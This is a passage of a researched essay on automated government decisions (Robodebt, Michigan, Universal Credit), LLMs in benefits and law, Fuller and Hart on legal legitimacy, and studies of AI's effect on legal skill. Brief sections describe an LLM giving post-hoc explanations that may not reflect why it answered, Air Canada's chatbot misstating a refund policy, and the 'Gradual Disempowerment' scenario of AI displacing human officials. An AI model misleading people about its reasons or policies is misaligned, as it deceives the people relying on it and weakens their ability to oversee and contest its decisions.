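The people accused also had trouble finding out why. A state audit in 2016 concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In 2015 some of the accused sued over the seizure of their pay and tax refunds in *Bauserman*, which the state fought for seven years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could receive damages, and the state settled for $20 million, compared with the $52 million the computer system had cost. Michigan Public (2022) notes that a cut-off date excluded some of those falsely accused. A judge gave the settlement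 final approval fifteen months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

### When a coder or a drafter changes the rule

Australian officials chose averaging deliberately, but in Colorado programmers changed the law, apparently without anyone in authority deciding to. Danielle Citron, an American law professor, reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the code of a system the state began using in 2004 for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. One rule denied food stamps to people with certain drug convictions, although Colorado law did not. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

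Citron's main point is that a programmer who misreads a rule changes it for everyone, without the public consultation an American agency normally has to hold before changing a rule. The coding experiments described earlier suggest that such misreadings are hard to avoid even when lawyers help.

In Britain, a court found fault with the rule itself. Universal Credit counts a claimant's earnings in monthly periods, according to the date the employer pays them. This is easy to automate because the tax authority already receives those dates. Four working single mothers were paid around the end of the month. When payday fell on a weekend or a holiday, their employers paid them early, so two months' wages were counted in one period and none in the next.

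This cost them money because claimants with children can earn a certain amount each month before the benefit starts to fall. Suppose that amount is £200, and that the benefit falls by 63p for each pound above it, the rate at the time. A mother who earns £1,000 in each of two months loses

2 × 0.63 × (1,000 − 200) = £1,008

If both payments land in the same period, she loses

0.63 × (2,000 − 200) = £1,134

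The weekend therefore leaves her £126 worse off, and her benefit also swings widely from month to month. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading of the regulations but held that it was irrational to make no exception for people in this position. The government had argued that changing the automated system would be costly and difficult. But the software was applying the regulations correctly, so the minister responsible for them had to change the regulations, and better code alone would not have helped these women.

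### What LLMs would change

An LLM would probably have handled parts of Robodebt better. It could have read a photograph of a payslip, asked a claimant which months she had worked, or noticed that a student's wages all came from a summer job. It could also have compared the program's specification with the statute and warned that they didn't match. But government lawyers had already given that warning in 2014, and an LLM instructed to average people's income would very likely have done so.

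LLMs could make the damage harder to undo. Robodebt applied the same mistake to everybody, so once the government conceded, it could identify and refund every debt that relied on averaging. An LLM judging each person's income from their documents might misread a payslip in one case and an employment contract in another, and might treat the same file differently on a second run. No single court ruling would cover everyone affected by its errors. An LLM can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong decision, which could discourage people from challenging it.

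An agency could avoid much of this by using the LLM only to extract facts, such as the dates on a payslip, and ordinary code to calculate the benefit. The claimant could check the facts, and if a court found the calculation unlawful, the agency could still correct the code and rerun it for everyone.

### Why people can't see how a decision was made

Critics often call automated decisions a "black box", a term that covers several problems needing different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016 that these include secrecy, people's inability to read code, and models too complicated for anyone to follow.

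Disclosure is the obvious remedy when an agency keeps its code secret. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports on a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, of which only four disclosed that they did so. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing a fraud detector's rules might help fraudsters, so an auditor with full access may be a better choice there. Disclosure also does not ensure that an agency fixes its errors. Newspapers were reporting wrong Robodebt demands by the end of 2016, but the income averaging continued for almost three more years.

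A claimant who can't read the published code needs a notice that gives reasons. The notice to the woman in the earlier example could read: "We assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, because your employer reported $26,000 and gave no dates." She would see the mistake immediately. Robodebt's notices didn't explain the calculation. A claimant also needs to be able to contact someone with the power to cancel the debt.

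Even the developers of a large neural network such as an LLM usually can't reconstruct why it gave a particular answer. If asked for its reasons, the model generates an explanation that may not describe what caused the answer. An agency can test the model by running thousands of cases through it, changing one fact at a time, to see whether something irrelevant such as a surname affects the result. These tests show how the model behaves in general, but they don't give an individual applicant the reason for her refusal. If the law entitles her to that reason, as it might when an official decides whether she is of "good character", the agency should not let the model make the decision.

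Even a simple program can be impossible for outsiders to follow. Since November 2025 an Australian government tool has determined how much home care older people receive. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as a rules-based algorithm, so in principle someone could trace every result. But the Ombudsman called it a "technological black box" in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The health department had published information about part of the tool earlier that month, but it was unclear whether outside experts could reproduce a result from this.

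### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Governments often promise that a person will check what the machine does. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, can weaken this protection. An article in Just Security describes how a reviewer may look closely at first, find few mistakes and gradually stop looking. The article offers no data, but other sources do.

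In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to alert them to a problem, those using it were more likely to miss the problem than those working without it. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

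Other studies are more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at an American child welfare hotline whose faulty software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do so because they had other information about the family. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's.

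Michigan's agency reversed 93% of the findings the computer made alone and 47.5% of those in which staff had some part. Staff may have stopped many false accusations, but they may also have received different kinds of cases. A reviewer who applies the same wrong rule as the computer will confirm its mistakes, and Michigan's staff still let through thousands of bad findings, mostly ones that relied on averaged wages.

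Reviewers also need the power to overrule the tool. Human assessors collect the information for Australia's aged care tool but can't change its result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and were given less support. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman concluded the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules for the tool, and perhaps still didn't. His investigation didn't test how often the tool was wrong. The department defends standard scoring as a way to share limited funds consistently, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

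An agency can measure whether its reviewers are catching the software's errors. If an audit shows that the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers change only 1% of its decisions, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. The agency could also slip files with known mistakes into the reviewers' queue and count how many they find.

### Where the law puts responsibility

Someone who wants to challenge an automated decision may first have to show that there was a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 as payment of his tax debt, including interest. He paid it, but the office then told him he still owed interest. The official who had entered the details into the letter template had not meant to waive the interest.

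The Federal Court ruled two to one against the taxpayer. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process and an outward expression of it, and nobody had made up their mind to waive the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must reflect how governments now make them. The majority's rule is awkward for citizens, who can see the letter but not the mental process behind it.

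Some statutes avoid this problem by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Australia's social security law does this, so the claimant has a decision to appeal. But the official who is legally responsible may never have seen the case.

Private companies have had less success in avoiding responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but it applied the ordinary legal rule that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether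 a person or a program wrote it. An American taxpayer who relies on the tax agency's online assistant has no comparable protection.

#### European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

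Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result without reading it. The EU's top court made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Having an official who nearly always follows the software's recommendation may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

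The EU's AI Act would add duties that apply before any harm occurs. AI counts as high-risk under the Act if public authorities use it to decide who gets essential benefits, or if it helps judges interpret and apply the law. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make the systems record what they do, and design them so that people can oversee them and override their results. The people overseeing them must be made aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

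The Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's rule of dividing someone's annual pay by 26 is one of those. A government could therefore face stricter duties for an LLM that reads payslips than for a simple program that sends debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. For benefit decisions, the duties should depend on what the software can do to people, whichever technology it uses.

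#### Australia after Robodebt

Since the Royal Commission, Australia has moved both to regulate automated decisions and to allow more of them. In July 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to lead work on rules for automated decisions across federal agencies. Meanwhile, it proposed a disability insurance bill that lets computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and making judgements. The bill passed in August, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026). Two weeks later, an independent member introduced a bill that would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

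Critics worry about the disability law because it is much harder to show that a computer has exercised a discretion wrongly than to show that it has breached a clear legal standard. Robodebt had such a standard, so a court could compare income averaging with a statute that required actual fortnightly income.

### Human officials make mistakes too

The best counterargument is that the officials whom software replaces were never especially reliable. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists greater accuracy and consistency among the possible benefits of automation. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Such a large difference is hard to explain by the merits of the cases, and applicants assigned to the stricter judge might never have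 known it.

Code makes some mistakes easier to find and correct. A tester can run the same claim through a program a thousand times, which nobody can do with a judge. Once an agency finds a wrong rule, it can fix it everywhere in a day and rerun old cases, as in the heating grant example. Retraining a thousand officials takes much longer, and some will keep doing what they did before.

But software also lets an agency make far more decisions. Suppose the officers who checked 20,000 Australian files a year got 10% of them wrong, which is 2,000 mistakes. A program that handled 20,000 files a week with a tenth of the officers' error rate would make 10,400 mistakes a year and harm about five times as many people.

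Robodebt also shows that a mistake can be easy to fix and still go uncorrected. Stopping the averaging was technically simple, but the government was counting on the scheme for most of A$1.7 billion in savings, and nothing forced the department to apply a tribunal's reasoning to anyone else. Parliament could legislate that when a tribunal rejects the rule behind an automated decision, the agency has 28 days to appeal or stop using the rule for everyone, and cannot collect the disputed debts in the meantime.

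## Does it matter if people no longer understand the rules they live under?

Suppose governments had fixed everything that went wrong in Australia and Michigan, and their software now applied the law correctly almost every time. Some critics would still object, because people would be living under rules they did not understand. Their objection combines three losses:

- Citizens can't follow the rules. A mother on a housing benefit sees what she received this month but can't tell what will happen if she takes an extra shift.
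- Experts can't check the machine. A welfare lawyer who has both the statute and the result can't tell whether the result is right.
- Lawmakers can't predict what a change will do. A legislature raises an earnings limit by £20 a month without knowing who will gain.

One of these losses can happen without the others. Americans who face several overlapping phase-outs can't follow their own tax bills, which Zelenak calls taxation without comprehension, but a tax lawyer can still work through the return by hand. Estonia's parliament exempted online casinos from tax without realizing it, though a careful reader of the clause could have noticed. Software can even help lawmakers predict a law's effects, as the French tax simulator does. So whether a loss of understanding matters depends on who has lost it and what they needed it for.

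### Fuller's eight conditions

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight different ways. To avoid Rex's mistakes, a lawmaker has to make rules that

1. are general, so that officials don't decide every case from scratch;
2. are available to the people they bind;
3. apply to future conduct and not to the past;
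4. are understandable;
5. don't contradict each other;
6. don't demand the impossible;
7. don't change so often that people can't plan around them;
8. match what officials actually do.

Fuller thought the purpose of law is to guide people's conduct by rules, and a rule can guide someone only if she can find out what it requires before she acts. In his view, a system that completely fails any one of his eight conditions isn't a legal system. Real systems all fall somewhat short, so in practice the conditions are a matter of degree. *Declaring Law* (2025) links the conditions to the maxims people follow in ordinary conversation, such as being clear and relevant, which would mean that an unintelligible statute fails for much the same reason as a mumbled instruction.

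### Would an explanation on request be enough?

An AI that explained any rule to anyone who asked would make the law more available and easier to understand. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, Daly uses the example of tax administration to argue that AI can strengthen the rule of law as well as weaken it. In *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?*, Papadaki (2025) expects LLMs to give people with little time or money a constant source of civic education.

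Many people have a lot to gain from AI that explains the law. *JudgmentLens* (2026) tested an AI tool for reading court judgments with 16 people who had no legal training. On average, they rated their own ability to read a judgment at 1.71 on a five-point scale. Publishing a judgment does little for people like them unless somebody explains it.

Fuller thought the law was worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred studied it, because others often copy those who are better informed. Publication also lets people criticise the law and notice when officials ignore it. An AI service that explains the law would have to preserve these benefits too, and several of Fuller's conditions for a legal system show where it might not.

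Rules should match what officials do. If an agency's chatbot explains a benefit one way and the agency decides claims another way, a claimant who relies on the chatbot follows a rule the agency doesn't apply. The agency could solve this by treating the chatbot's answers as binding, but American agencies currently don't.

Stability is harder to guarantee. In the heating grant example, suppose an LLM decides who "lives alone" and doesn't count students who come home for the holidays as residents. The supplier then releases a new version that does count them. Thousands of pensioners lose the grant, though the legislature hasn't changed the statute. Lawmakers also can't know how next year's model will interpret a phrase they choose today. Before switching versions, the agency could run old cases through the new one and treat any change in the results as a change of rule, which it would have to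 announce and justify.

Explanations of individual cases can also hide the general rule. A pensioner who learns only that she doesn't qualify can't tell whether her neighbour was treated the same way, or whether the rule is unfair. She could ask the chatbot about the neighbour, but she would have to suspect a problem first. A reliable explanation of their own case may therefore be enough for people who want to obey the law, but at least some people still have to be able to read the rules themselves in order to criticise or change them.

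### Hart's society of officials

Hart set a lower standard for the existence of a legal system. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argues that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", a shared practice for identifying what counts as law. In Britain, for example, officials treat what Parliament enacts as law. Hart thought officials have to accept this rule as a standard for their own conduct, while ordinary citizens only have to obey the laws it identifies.

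In an extreme case, only officials would accept and use the system's tests of what is law. Hart called such a society "deplorably sheeplike" and warned that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but he saw little reason to deny that it had a legal system. Fuller would object to calling it one if the officials' rules were secret or unintelligible. Even if Hart is right, the people living under such a system are no safer because it counts as law.

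Hart's officials at least understand the system. If they too begin to depend on AI, it is less clear that Hart's own condition is met. He compares an official to the scorer in a game, who applies a scoring rule he accepts, while an outside observer can only report that the players recognise the rule. A judge who adopts an LLM's reading of a statute without being able to assess it is in some ways closer to the observer, since she can report the model's reading but can't explain why it is the law.

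If judges go back to the statute and correct the AI model when it seems wrong, Parliament's enactments are still the test of what is law, and the model is just an aid. But Hart says that a rule of recognition, the rule for identifying what counts as law, exists in what officials actually do. So if judges treat the model's answer as final, its output could become the test of law without anyone having voted for that.

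Avery (2026) asks in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* whether law that AI has produced or substantially shaped can be fully legitimate, even if the AI reasons exactly as a good human lawyer would. Making the AI more accurate or transparent wouldn't answer that question. Fuller (1958) argued in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that law that deserves loyalty "must represent a human achievement". By Hart's test, a statute that an AI drafted is valid if the legislature enacts it properly.

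Whether legislators understand a statute seems more important than who wrote the first draft. If they can explain what it does and why they voted for it, the statute is still a human achievement in a meaningful sense. That is much harder to claim if nobody in the chamber could explain it, whoever drafted it.

### Officials who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing human officials with AI could be dangerous even if AI never suddenly seizes power. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. People also write, interpret and enforce the law, and they can use their discretion or refuse an order. If AI does more of this work, governments will have less need to keep their citizens' support.

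Kulveit and colleagues warn that the legal system could then become "increasingly alien" to the people living under it. In their milder scenario, elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Officials who wanted to review the AI's decisions might need more AI to do it. In the extreme scenario, AI systems write rules that suit machines, and people can no longer understand or use the law without AI's help.

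This argument is about where current trends could lead, and it relies partly on analogy. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to respond to them less. The comparison makes the danger plausible but doesn't establish how likely it is. A legislature could also keep human judges and officials because voters insist on it, even if machines were cheaper.

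Robodebt gives some evidence for both sides. Human officials ran it for years, so having people in charge does not guarantee humane government. Some lawyers and tribunal members did object, though, because they could compare the income averaging with the statute. Officials ignored their objections, but there would have been none if nobody in the system had been able to make that comparison.

A chatbot that explained every rule perfectly wouldn't remove this danger, because citizens can understand exactly what a government is doing to them and still be unable to stop it.

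### How automated courts could change what people want

People may also stop wanting some of what human judges provide. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) distinguishes two ideals. Under "equitable justice", a judge uses discretion and moral judgement to reach a fair result in a particular case. Under "codified justice", courts apply standard procedures the same way every time.

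AI is better suited to codified justice, which applies standardized rules, than to justice that relies on discretion. Re and Solow-Niederman expect that as courts adopt AI, people will get used to fast, apparently impartial decisions and value consistency more. They think discretion will then seem wasteful, which will encourage further automation. They expect the effect to be greatest in criminal cases and appeals, where moral judgement has traditionally mattered most.

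They give the example of a murder law that requires the killer to have had a "malignant heart". If AI could efficiently decide the rest of the case from measurable facts, having people judge the defendant's heart might start to seem like a distraction. A legislature could then remove the moral element and redefine murder in terms a machine can assess. Hildebrandt similarly warns that a focus on efficiency in legal technology can mean "prioritizing what is countable over what counts".

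A review in Jotwell notes that codified justice isn't new, and that Re and Solow-Niederman cite American sentencing guidelines as a precedent. Congress created those guidelines partly because judges gave very different sentences for similar crimes. People can have good reasons to want judges to have less discretion. An asylum seeker whose chances depend heavily on which judge hears the case would probably prefer a more consistent system.

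The more serious worry is that people who have never seen discretion used well won't know what they have given up. People still seem to want discretion. In the German survey, respondents often worried about the lack of a human element if AI settled a rent dispute. Researchers could repeat the survey in places where courts have used AI for several years and see whether fewer people raise this concern.

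### People have always relied on lawyers

The best reply to all this is that most people have never understood much of the law they live under. They ask a lawyer, a trade union or a clerk at the town hall. *Human Law, Human Lawyers and the Emerging AI Faith* (Gentile, 2024) quotes a writer who observed in 1989 that nobody could realistically know all the statutes that govern our lives. Hart also mentions that private people may identify the law through their advisers. If a tenant can rely on a lawyer's reading of her lease without endangering the rule of law, it isn't obvious why she can't rely on a machine's.

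Lawyers have professional duties that chatbots do not. Gentile lists loyalty and confidentiality among these duties, and cites an English court's statement that clients must be able to trust solicitors "to the ends of the earth". A regulator can stop a dishonest lawyer from practising. Chatbots are not licensed in this way, but a legislature could impose similar duties on the companies that run them.

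Another difference is that there are many lawyers, and they disagree. Suppose a tenant's lawyer thinks a lease allows her to sublet a room and the landlord's lawyer thinks it doesn't. They go to court, and the ruling settles the point for other tenants. If both sides ask the same LLM and accept the same answer, there is no lawsuit. That saves both sides money if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, neither has a reason to find out.

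Finally, opposing lawyers, judges and legal scholars can correct a lawyer, because they can read the same texts and argue that the advice was wrong. They learn to do this through long training. Salinas et al. describe cultivating judgement as the central task of legal education, and note that students learn to argue both sides of a new kind of case. Gentile points out that courts have established ways to review laws but not to scrutinise the data and algorithms behind an AI's interpretation.

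This last difference matters most because a legislature can regulate chatbot companies and encourage competition between them, but it can't quickly replace a generation of lawyers who never learned to interpret a statute without AI. Citizens who rely on AI are in much the same position as citizens who rely on lawyers, but only as long as enough experts can still tell when the AI is wrong.

### Does using AI weaken legal skill?

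Most experiments on lawyers and AI measure how well people work while using AI. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 improved law students' performance on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, where upper-level law students produced better work with a reasoning model or with an AI tool that retrieves legal sources than without AI.

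*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that AI made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases that the defendant hadn't contested. It also describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI that highlighted passages cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting may help keep readers engaged with the original text. But none of these results shows what people can do once they no longer have the tool.

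#### The Minnesota experiment

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested that directly with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota. The subject was one few students would know, restrictions on personal property that also bind later owners. There were four tasks:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources, 12 pages in all, and write a memo summarising the rule. Half of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to check its output against the sources. The other half worked without AI.
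2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, again without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

Students who had used AI for the first task did better on the third than those who hadn't, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse because they wouldn't have absorbed the material. Their first memos had also been 50% to 70% better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. When the researchers took the quality of the first memo into account, the AI group's later advantage disappeared. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, concludes that AI had helped the students understand the law, and that this understanding helped them later.

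But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that the students could look at their first memos during the third task. A student with a better first memo could have written a better second one by consulting it, without having understood or remembered more. Controlling for the first memo's quality would remove the advantage in that case too. The multiple-choice test is better evidence of what students retained, because they had no notes. It showed no loss of comprehension among those who had used AI, which is reassuring, though a six-question test could easily miss a small effect.

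A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to read and write properly. Schwarcz replied that the researchers had tested the limit beforehand and that this group used 69.46 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit could also mean that many students ran out of time. The experiment may therefore show only that AI helps people learn when they are in a hurry, as lawyers often are, and not that it helps them learn in general.

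In the fourth task, students with weak second memos tended to improve them with AI, but those with strong ones often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that the students with strong memos were tired and short of time, and accepted changes that made their wording less precise. These students were the best able to judge the AI's suggestions, so even skilled people may fail to check AI's work properly when they are tired and rushed.

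#### Longer-term learning

Experiments outside law suggest that the effect depends on what people use AI for. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The students with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. An earlier version of the paper reports a slightly smaller effect, equal to about six percentage points.

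Students who used AI to explain concepts also wrote better essays a week later without it. Those who had AI generate text for them wrote better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation.

Some studies are more pessimistic but hard to rely on. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) reports that uncontrolled use of AI left Hungarian students disengaged and with a poor understanding of their course. However, complaints about the experiment reached the government, and the researchers had to merge the two groups for the final exam, which removed the most important comparison.

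*AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of bar exam preparation, randomly assigned 131 students to three kinds of AI teaching. It can show which kind works best, but it too leaves open whether students would have learned more without AI.

No study seems to have measured whether lawyers lose skill after years of using AI, or whether new lawyers fail to develop it. In the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said he knew of no data on AI's long-term effect on skill, which he considered the biggest risk. In medicine, a 2025 study that Contractor and Reyes cite found signs that endoscopists lost skill after routinely using AI, but looking for abnormalities on a screen is quite different from interpreting a statute.

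Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes and gives closed-book exams, because he thinks students need to develop legal skills before they can use AI well. A law school could test this by randomly assigning half its first-year classes to work without AI, then giving everyone the same closed-book test at graduation and again five years later. The test should include some AI-written legal advice with mistakes in it, to see which group finds more of them. Models would be much better by then, but the students would still need to notice when one was wrong.
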